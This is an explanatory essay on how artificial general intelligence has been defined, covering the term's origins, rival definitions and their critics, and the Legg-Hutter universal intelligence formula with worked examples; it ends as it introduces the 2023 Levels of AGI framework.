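# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and tests of ability outside the training domain

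## What have people meant by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad abilities, unlike the many AI systems that can do only one kind of task. People who use the term disagree about how many kinds of task an AGI must handle, how well it must handle them, and whether it must already have the skills or only be able to learn them. The term began with a few researchers on the margins of their field, and several leading AI companies now state AGI as their goal.

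The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task, such as filtering spam or playing chess. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that Deep Blue, which was programmed only for chess, could not even play draughts (checkers), let alone drive a car.

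There are far too many chess positions for anyone to store a good move for each, so Deep Blue had to find moves in positions its makers had never looked at. Researchers call this ability to handle new situations generalisation. Deep Blue generalised very well from one chess position to another, but its ability did not extend beyond chess.

Most AI systems today learn from examples and practice tasks, called training data, whereas older systems followed rules that people wrote by hand. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, then sorts new messages. A system's training domain is the kinds of task covered by its training data or its developers' preparation. Sorting a message that contains a new scam is inside the spam filter's domain, but translating that message is outside it. Success at tasks outside the domain is called out-of-domain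 ability, or often "out-of-distribution" in technical papers. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score measures how well a system did on those tasks, and how well it predicts performance on others depends on how well the system generalises.

### Where the term came from

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the following year, according to Nautilus's *How Artificial Intelligence Got Its Name* (2026). The aim was general from the start. McCarthy and three colleagues wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems "now reserved for humans", according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a timeline of such statements from 1947 to 2025. The word "general" became necessary only after the field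 had drifted away from that aim.

Accounts differ on when the term "artificial general intelligence" was coined. Science News's 2025 article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the mid-20th century but cites no text. That date fits "artificial intelligence" and was probably applied to the longer term by mistake. The earliest documented use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology.

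Gubrud was writing about war, and he feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies would set off an arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He added that they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. AI researchers took no notice of his definition.

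The phrase reappeared about five years later, and this time it stayed in use. According to Goertzel's August 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on powerful, broadly capable AI around 2002, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm about it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

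He saw two drawbacks in the obvious alternative, "strong AI". The philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether a programmed computer really has a mind, and its antonym, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of a program like Deep Blue. In the resulting book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) argued that "human-level intelligence" was also unsuitable because people are good at some things and poor at others, which makes "human level" hard to apply to a machine built very differently.

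Sources disagree on the date of that book. Goertzel gives 2005 and the timeline repeats it, but the copyright page has 2007, as do the citations in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The phrase was in use well before either date. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists the forthcoming volume as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Voss (2002), in an essay that became another of its chapters, uses "AGI" as a familiar abbreviation. The reliable dates are 1997 for the first known use of the phrase, 2002 for the coinage that spread and 2007 for the book's publication.

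The editors wanted a name that researchers could rally around. Their preface opens with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, that AI had produced only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives the same motive in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* She says that after Deep Blue, some researchers felt that colleagues had lost sight of the original goal, and used the new term to return to it. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time. Much of the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped the whole field, however.

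### How companies took it up

OpenAI did the most to bring the term from conferences into business. Its 2018 charter says the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and gives what is now probably the most quoted definition of the term. Others then took up the term. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made AGI its main aim.

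Definitions of artificial general intelligence narrowed as the term became better known. In 1970 Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A well-known later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, was that a machine should walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. After robots turned out to be poor at handling objects, common definitions dropped physical tasks, as Mitchell notes. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News describes a further narrowing, to only the economically valuable part of that computer work.

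Many people now take AGI to mean something cleverer than any human, or even conscious, according to Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text, and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT) could barely put a sentence together, but he counts them as general.

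Because AGI has so many meanings, a speaker can announce that it has arrived without choosing one. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither specified a definition or a test.

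### Two questions that sort the definitions

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only learn to do them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. One of the coauthors, the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, had called for retiring the term in 2022.

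Here are five influential wordings, with the answers that each implies.

| Who and when | Core of the wording | Do or learn? | Which tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, 2005 | "perform the tasks for which humans get paid" | Do | Paid human work |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Solve varied complex problems, and learn to handle "new problems that they didn't know about" when their makers built them | Both | Open-ended, with no tie to human tasks |
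| OpenAI, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Do | Most work of economic value |
| François Chollet, 2019 | "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" | Learn | Whatever range of tasks one specifies |
| Demis Hassabis, 2024 | "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Do | Nearly all human mental tasks |

Some of these definitions don't fit neatly into one category in the table. Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote of "human-level" AI and did not use the term AGI, proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. This tests what machines can do, but Nilsson also argued against building a special machine for each job. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, so he saw learning as the way to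 pass the test.

Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, defined intelligence, and AGI only by extension. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and practice into skill at new tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from the old ones. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree, with no threshold.

Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, defines AGI more broadly than OpenAI but sets a lower standard of performance. His systems must be able to do "pretty much any" cognitive task, while OpenAI's must outperform humans at "most" valuable work. Because he specifies cognitive tasks, his definition does not require physical work such as plumbing, which OpenAI's wording does not expressly exclude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used a looser definition than the one in his company's charter. In 2025 he called AGI "a weakly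 defined term" and described a system that tackles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Such a system would only have to match humans, and "many fields" could cover much less than "most" work.

Goertzel and Pennachin also required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, neither of which the sorting questions cover. OpenAI kept the autonomy requirement ("highly autonomous"), but none of the later definitions in the table includes self-understanding.

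### One system, five verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and answers customers without supervision, and does all of this better than the staff it replaces. The company trained it on records of exactly this work. Someone then tries to teach it a new board game whose rules fit on one page. A ten-year-old plays passably after an afternoon, but the system still makes illegal moves after a thousand games. It does no better with any other skill that its training left out.

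This system has a strong claim to be AGI under OpenAI's definition because it is autonomous and outperforms people at office work. It qualifies if office work makes up most economically valuable work, but not if jobs like nursing, building and farming outweigh it. The board game doesn't affect the answer, since hardly anybody earns a living from it. Nilsson's test measures progress by the fraction of jobs a system can do. This system gets credit for each office job but none for plumbing or midwifery, so it has made partial progress.

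The system should fail Hassabis's definition, because learning a board game is a cognitive task that humans can do. His phrase "pretty much any" could allow for failure at one game, but hardly for an inability to learn anything new, which rules out an unlimited number of tasks. The system meets Goertzel and Pennachin's requirement for varied, complex problem-solving, but not their requirement for learning problems that were unknown to it when its makers built it. It does worst on Chollet's measure, because its office skill came from so much training on the same work that it counts for little, and the system is close to hopeless at gaining new skills. Even so, the result is a low position on a scale rather than a pass or fail.

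A defender of the job-based definitions could object that a system unable to learn would soon be useless in a real office, because software and laws change and clients bring problems that nobody has seen before. This is a strong objection, and if it is right, definitions based on doing work implicitly require the ability to learn. How much learning they require depends on how far the new work departs from the old. For example, a change in tax rates is a much smaller step than a change of profession.

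The classifications also reverse for the opposite kind of machine, one that knows almost nothing on its first day but can master any game or trade within a week. It would not meet OpenAI's definition on that first day, but it would score very high on Chollet's measure. Goldfeder and colleagues would side with Chollet, since they propose dropping the word "general" and judging systems by how quickly they acquire new skills.

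### Unfamiliar tasks in the early writings

The idea that a general system should handle things nobody prepared it for was already present when the term was new. It is half of Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, and they used it to judge earlier programs. Their opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, discusses the General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into ever smaller subgoals until simple rules could handle each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. Despite the program's name, Goertzel and Pennachin did not count these as general problems, because the program did no learning. Their list of what an AGI should have includes the ability to get better at "novel types of problems" with experience.

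Voss went further and more or less equated generality with adaptability. He placed adaptability on a continuum from fixed, built-in responses, through the considerable learning ability of a dog, to human learning. He argued that an AGI should be able to acquire "totally novel abilities", including recognising patterns that reach it through different senses and in unfamiliar settings. This clearly anticipates Chollet's view of general intelligence as a matter of degree, tied to learning, though Voss's continuum does not allow for prior knowledge and practice as Chollet does.

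Bostrom and Yudkowsky described the same property while writing about safety, in a chapter that circulated by 2011 and was published in 2014. They noted that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can learn to do both by watching, and that people have walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors had to deal with a vacuum. The designer of an AGI, they argued, could not list and guard against each thing that might go wrong, as the designer of a nuclear reactor can, because the AGI would operate "across many novel contexts that cannot be predicted in advance". They therefore treated unfamiliar situations as part of what the term meant and as the reason such a system's safety would be hard to guarantee.

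None of these passages sets a threshold for AGI, and people who share the idea can still disagree about whether the same machines qualify. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, since language models could do things their makers had not directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser in 2026 that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. He said it should have read far less than a person has and learn much better.

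## Why do critics say these definitions do not help?

Agüera y Arcas and Bach know much the same AI systems but disagree about whether any of them is an AGI. Critics blame the term for such disagreements, and they raise three objections that need separate answers. Some say the term has become too vague to use now that AI is so capable, others say it never had a coherent meaning, and others say AGI is a bad goal for research however anyone defines it.

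### A vague word at close range

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that AGI is no longer a useful term. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and thinks the fuzziness did little harm while AI was far from achieving any of them. When all AI was narrow, people understood that AGI meant something far more capable, even if they imagined different machines.

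Today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with some software tools attached. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. Toner thinks the term AGI stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was general in a way no earlier AI had been but was below human level at most things.

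Her argument depends on AI having improved unevenly. If it had risen smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have needed to choose between them. Instead, its abilities are jagged, meaning that a system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The image comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, described in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

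Definitions of AGI lead to different conclusions about AI with uneven abilities because some count paid work, some count mental tasks and some count learning. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to the AGI Society. These scores prove little by themselves because a benchmark's makers decide how hard it is. Housework is a clearer case because most adults can do it. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). That failure matters only under definitions that include physical work, where it counts heavily against a claim of AGI.

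In early 2026, however, the best-known definitions still led to the same answer about whether AGI existed. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, checked four prominent ones, including OpenAI's, and concluded that AI met none of them. It was still worse than almost all humans at managing tasks longer than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego reached the opposite conclusion in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They declined to give a definition, and argued that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too. Erika Johnson's article about the comment for the university quotes Chen as saying that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem,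 so an AGI need not either.

So the disagreement at that point was mostly between the prominent definitions and looser standards, a narrower split than Toner describes. The split should widen as AI improves, because jagged systems are likely to meet some of the four definitions well before the others.

### Feasible, consistent and assessable

Goldfeder and colleagues think the definitions were flawed from the start. They argue that a definition is useful as a goal only if it is feasible, internally consistent and assessable. A definition is feasible if a system could in principle meet it, and assessable if researchers can measure progress towards it. To be consistent, a definition that claims generality must describe something truly general. They apply these criteria to seven entries in a table and judge that none meets all three.

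In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments", by which they meant every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as not feasible because, they argue, the "no free lunch" theorem rules out a single method that works best on every problem.

To see how the theorem works, suppose a system has to learn a rule that sorts four objects into "yes" and "no". There are 16 possible rules. Once the system has seen the answers for three of the objects, two rules remain, one with "yes" for the fourth object and one with "no". If all 16 rules were equally likely to begin with, any method of guessing the last answer is right half the time.

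The no free lunch theorem assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption "misguided", because the real world has many patterns that a learner can exploit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that a learner that favours simple rules can do well across structured problems, although no real computer could run the ideal version of such a learner.

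*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) points out that every learner fails at some task that another learner can master. This rules out a machine that can learn everything, but not one that can learn nearly everything people would want to teach it. It also doesn't prevent Legg and Hutter's measure from ranking real systems, even if none of them could get the top score.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks to learn can devote almost no energy to each. This argument holds only if the tasks have nothing in common. The researchers accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that tasks can also interfere with one another.

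Some critics reject Hassabis's definition as inconsistent because it is limited to humans and to mental tasks, and so isn't really general. They take "general" to mean "universal", but the people who popularised the term did not. Goertzel, one of those people, accepted that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general" (quoted in New Savanna's *A note on AGI as concept*, 2022).

Goldfeder and colleagues expect some readers to dismiss this as a quarrel about semantics. They answer that semantics matter a great deal when a definition sets the goal of a whole field. They consider imitating humans far too limited a goal, and say that belief in human generality has led people to pursue it. They may be right that the goal is too limited, but that would not make Hassabis's wording contradictory.

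They object that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition. Because it concerns what a system can already do, testers would have to keep adding benchmarks as the number of tasks grew. This is a better objection than the other two, and Togelius develops it further. Their table repeats OpenAI's wording, mistakenly credited to researchers at Google DeepMind, with the verdict "not consistent". They do say that a definition can fail in several ways and that they give only one for each.

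### Are humans general?

The charge of inconsistency rests on the surprising claim that human intelligence is not general. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people very good at what survival required, such as moving about, seeing and planning, and that people hardly notice how poor they are at everything else. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. He is good by human standards, but programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that humans in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad than the rest.

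LeCun had made the same case on a podcast in December 2025, calling general intelligence "complete BS". He explained the chess example by saying that people don't have enough memory to search through every possible line of play (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*).

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, and so could in principle learn anything computable. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk backed him, posting "Demis is right".

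Goldfeder and colleagues answered that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because they do not act well in every computable environment (Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence) and cannot adapt to every computable task. The researchers doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can deal with only "a tiny sliver" of possible problems.

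People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. For example, ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible rules for sorting objects into two groups by those features, a number with 309 digits. But almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list nearly all of its 1,024 answers, and nobody has any use for them. People could fail to learn almost all possible rules and still learn most of the ones that matter.

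Hassabis's argument has a weakness too, because it would make far too many things general. A 1980s home computer is also approximately a Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot do the hard part, working out what program would solve a new problem.

The chess example concerns how well people perform and is little evidence of how many things they can learn. Carlsen could learn draughts, which Deep Blue could not. Whether humans are general therefore depends on whether one counts all possible tasks or only those that somebody has a reason to do. Hassabis has the better case if only the latter count, which is also closer to what most people mean by "general".

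Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the concept altogether. She compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, and says it refers to nothing real. Chen and colleagues call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. 4gravitons' blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), which quotes Vallor, replies instead that if AGI just means AI that can do the work people get paid for, it may not matter whether general intelligence exists.

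### A list of tasks that keeps growing

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote the book *Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the economic meaning has its own problem. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (Togelius, 2025), he tried to find the most defensible definition before rejecting it. His candidate is a system that can do about 90% of economically important tasks, excluding physical ones, with hardly any instruction, and that matches an average professional in speed, cost and quality.

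Togelius then points out that technology keeps changing which tasks are economically important. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and typesetting and checking spelling were later skilled jobs. Machines took over all of this work, and people found other things to do. He concludes that on a literal reading of the economic definition, humanity has already reached AGI several times. That goes too far, since each of those machines did a single job and the definition requires one system that does nearly all of them. Still, the changing set of important tasks is a real difficulty for the definition.

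One of the two repairs he considers is to fix the list at a particular date, such as January 2025. He grants that this could work but finds it too "ephemeral" for such a famous concept. Statisticians accept a similar limitation when they measure inflation with a basket of goods that they revise periodically. A dated list therefore seems a reasonable target, as long as people state the date.

The other way to fix the definition is to include every task that will ever become important. The definition would then cover anything a human could possibly do. Nobody knows what that includes, so testers would have to wait decades for a verdict. Togelius gives the example of Jesus, who may have been a capable carpenter but could not have known that the world would one day need software engineers or that humans could do the job.

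Togelius is right that no test could certify a system for all future work, but the same is true of people. Employers cannot check whether a graduate will cope with the jobs of 2060, so they judge by how the graduate has handled unfamiliar work so far. Testers could likewise give a machine tasks invented after its training ended. The results would be evidence, though not a guarantee, of how it would handle future tasks.

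Even with a fixed list, someone has to decide what counts as human performance. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on the tasks or the resources each side may use. The time limit alone can reverse a result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2025 comparison on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the humans scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. A definition could specify which people to compare against and how long each side gets, but the short popular ones do not.

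### Values inside the goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to making AGI the goal of a whole field, so even a perfect definition would not satisfy them. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | One of the paper's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Media reports that repeat claims about AGI uncritically |
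| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can refute | Researchers who present a model's skill with images as "imagination" |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Political and ethical choices pass for technical ones | Definitions of "universal intelligence" |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that lacks merit | The pursuit of top benchmark scores |
| Generality Debt | "General" lets developers put off deciding what a system is for | Papers that rely on generality without defining it |
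| Normalized Exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say in the goals | Claims that AI can replace experts, made without asking those experts |

The point about values comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, so it gives little weight to looking after one's own children or parents. A definition that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. The three researchers don't regard such choices as mistakes, but they want people to make them openly and debate them.

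Dropping the term "AGI" does not remove these choices. On a 2026 earnings call, Huang said that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He proposed asking instead whether AI does productive work and generates "profitable tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write). TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* objected that scams are also profitable.

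The 2025 paper argues more convincingly that the traps exist than that the pursuit of AGI is to blame for them. As its authors acknowledge, researchers also chase benchmark scores and leave terms undefined in areas of AI unrelated to AGI. To support their claim that pursuing AGI makes these problems worse, they give examples and cite other critics, but they do not compare groups that pursue AGI with groups that don't.

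Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and a larger role for outsiders in choosing them. They admit that they cannot rule out the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They mainly answer that a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully researchers use them.

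### A dispute that evidence may not settle

If values are part of what "AGI" means, better evidence about what AI can do may not end the argument. Aguilera Briones (2026) makes this case in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. Competent speakers disagree endlessly about how to apply concepts like democracy, because applying them also involves a judgement of worth. The 2023 claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI fits the pattern, since critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence.

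Aguilera Briones also used several families of definitions to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance but not under those based on learning new skills or on psychological testing. Definitions based on economic value gave no clear answer because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the paper says others still need to repeat the exercise.

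The paper claims only a partial fit with Gallie's account. Gallie thought that rival users of a contested concept all accept a common example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. Goldfeder and colleagues reject even human beings, the obvious candidate for such an example.

Evidence could still make the dispute matter much less. A machine that outperformed experts at almost all paid work, learned new skills as quickly as a person and could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would meet nearly every definition. The main people still to object would be those who require consciousness or a brain like a human's. Evidence doesn't settle the question while machines meet some definitions and not others, which is the situation Toner describes. How long that lasts depends on how uneven AI's abilities remain.

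### What can be said for keeping the word

Vagueness alone is a poor reason to give up a word. Toner herself names love, justice and freedom as concepts that are useful despite being vague. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a similar argument that disagreement over the meaning of privacy helps the concept adapt to new technology.

A vague goal can also bring researchers together, as AGI did in its early years. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was "a nutcase". AI research has little need for that kind of encouragement now. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not oppose shared goals on principle, and say that a crisis such as climate change may call for one.

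Todd gives a stronger reason to keep a line at the human level. An AI that can do only part of what people do remains a tool that makes them more productive. One that could do almost everything people do could act independently, and would be more like a huge addition to the workforce. Todd thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth or to humans losing control. If so, the human level matters even though its boundary is unclear. But a jagged system, such as one that is superb at scientific research and poor at most other jobs, might have similar effects without reaching that level. Todd accepts this, and recommends more precise terms whenever possible.

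Some critics suggest replacement terms that are no more precise. For AI far beyond today's, Toner suggests "superintelligence", which she describes as roughly "far smarter than humans in most or all ways". She concedes that this term is also vague and works only because such AI is still far away. By her own argument, the term will stop working as AI approaches that level, and one of her readers replied that its meaning was already slipping.

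Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn tasks humans can't do that have "utility". They admit they have not defined utility, and "any task humans can do" has the problem Togelius raises, that the list of such tasks keeps growing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is vaguer than AGI.

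The critics are more helpful when they name specific milestones. Toner's include AI that carries out all AI research and development by itself, and AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. Todd suggests making such a milestone more exact by asking whether AI progress would slow more if developers stopped using AI or if they fired all their human researchers.

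## Can general intelligence be defined exactly enough to measure?

Some researchers have kept the idea of general intelligence, rather than replacing it with specific milestones, and tried to define it exactly enough to measure. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, helped develop a formula in 2007, a scale of levels in 2023 and a plan for psychological testing in 2026. In October 2025, a separate group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a test scored out of 100. Anyone who designs such a measure has to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each one.

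### A sum over all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns Legg and Marcus Hutter's short definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on. In each round the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, then picks an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

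One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a coin game. A player guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after a while and starts guessing none or two. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern, since the rules of the environment determine what earns a reward.

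An agent also scores higher if it learns quickly, because no environment may give more than 1 in total reward, however long it runs, and some give most of that early. In another example, the agent has to alternate between two actions, and the available reward halves every round. An agent that wastes the first three rounds can earn at most 1/8 afterwards, and one that wastes the first ten can earn at most 1/1,024.

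The remaining problem is how to combine the results. A computer could simulate infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They measure an environment's complexity, K, by the length in bits (ones and zeros) of the shortest computer program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the weight. The intelligence of an agent π is then

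Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn there, and Σ means adding up the results for all environments.

Suppose only two environments existed, with programs of 3 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/2<sup>3</sup> = 1/8 and 1/2<sup>10</sup> = 1/1,024. Three imaginary agents would score as follows.

| Agent | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 10-bit environment | Score |
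|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Beginner | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| All-rounder | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1129 |

The beginner scores 64 times as high as the specialist, although it is useless in the harder environment and only half successful in the easy one. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

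Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best one. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. They conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link they make between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

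Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. But simplicity may not be the right basis for the weights, since the tasks people care about are rarely simple in this sense. A realistic simulation of a hospital might need a program of a million bits. Its weight would then be 1/2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, so skill at running the hospital would have almost no effect on an agent's score.

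### Why nobody can calculate the score

To find K, a tester has to find the shortest program that describes the environment, and no general method can do that. The length of any program that describes the environment is an upper limit on K. To show that no shorter program describes it, the tester would have to run all the shorter ones and check their output. Some might never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop. Testers can keep improving their estimate of K without knowing whether they have reached the true value. They would also have to find K for infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that a practical test based on the formula is hard to build, and they use an approximation.

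The formula also leaves open the choice of programming language, or, in the theory, of the "reference machine" that runs the program, and a program's length depends on that choice. Suppose the 3-bit environment in the example is the coin game and the 10-bit one is chess. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 3 bits and the coin game 10. The weights would swap, so the specialist would score 0.125 and the beginner about 0.0005.

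Legg and Hutter reply that the choice of language hardly matters. Any of these languages can imitate any other through a translating program, so changing the language adds at most the translator's length to K, and they expect that length to be small for reasonable languages. This argument is more reassuring for very long programs than for short ones. Short programs have the largest weights, and a difference of seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. The mathematics also doesn't determine which languages are reasonable.

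### A ladder of levels

Legg's next attempt, written with colleagues at Google DeepMind, was much closer to everyday use. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) classifies systems by performance and breadth. It reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them. For example, a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should require the ability to learn new tasks but not the ability to do physical work. It should also accept a demonstration as sufficient, without requiring that the system be put to use, because laws or public opinion might prevent that.

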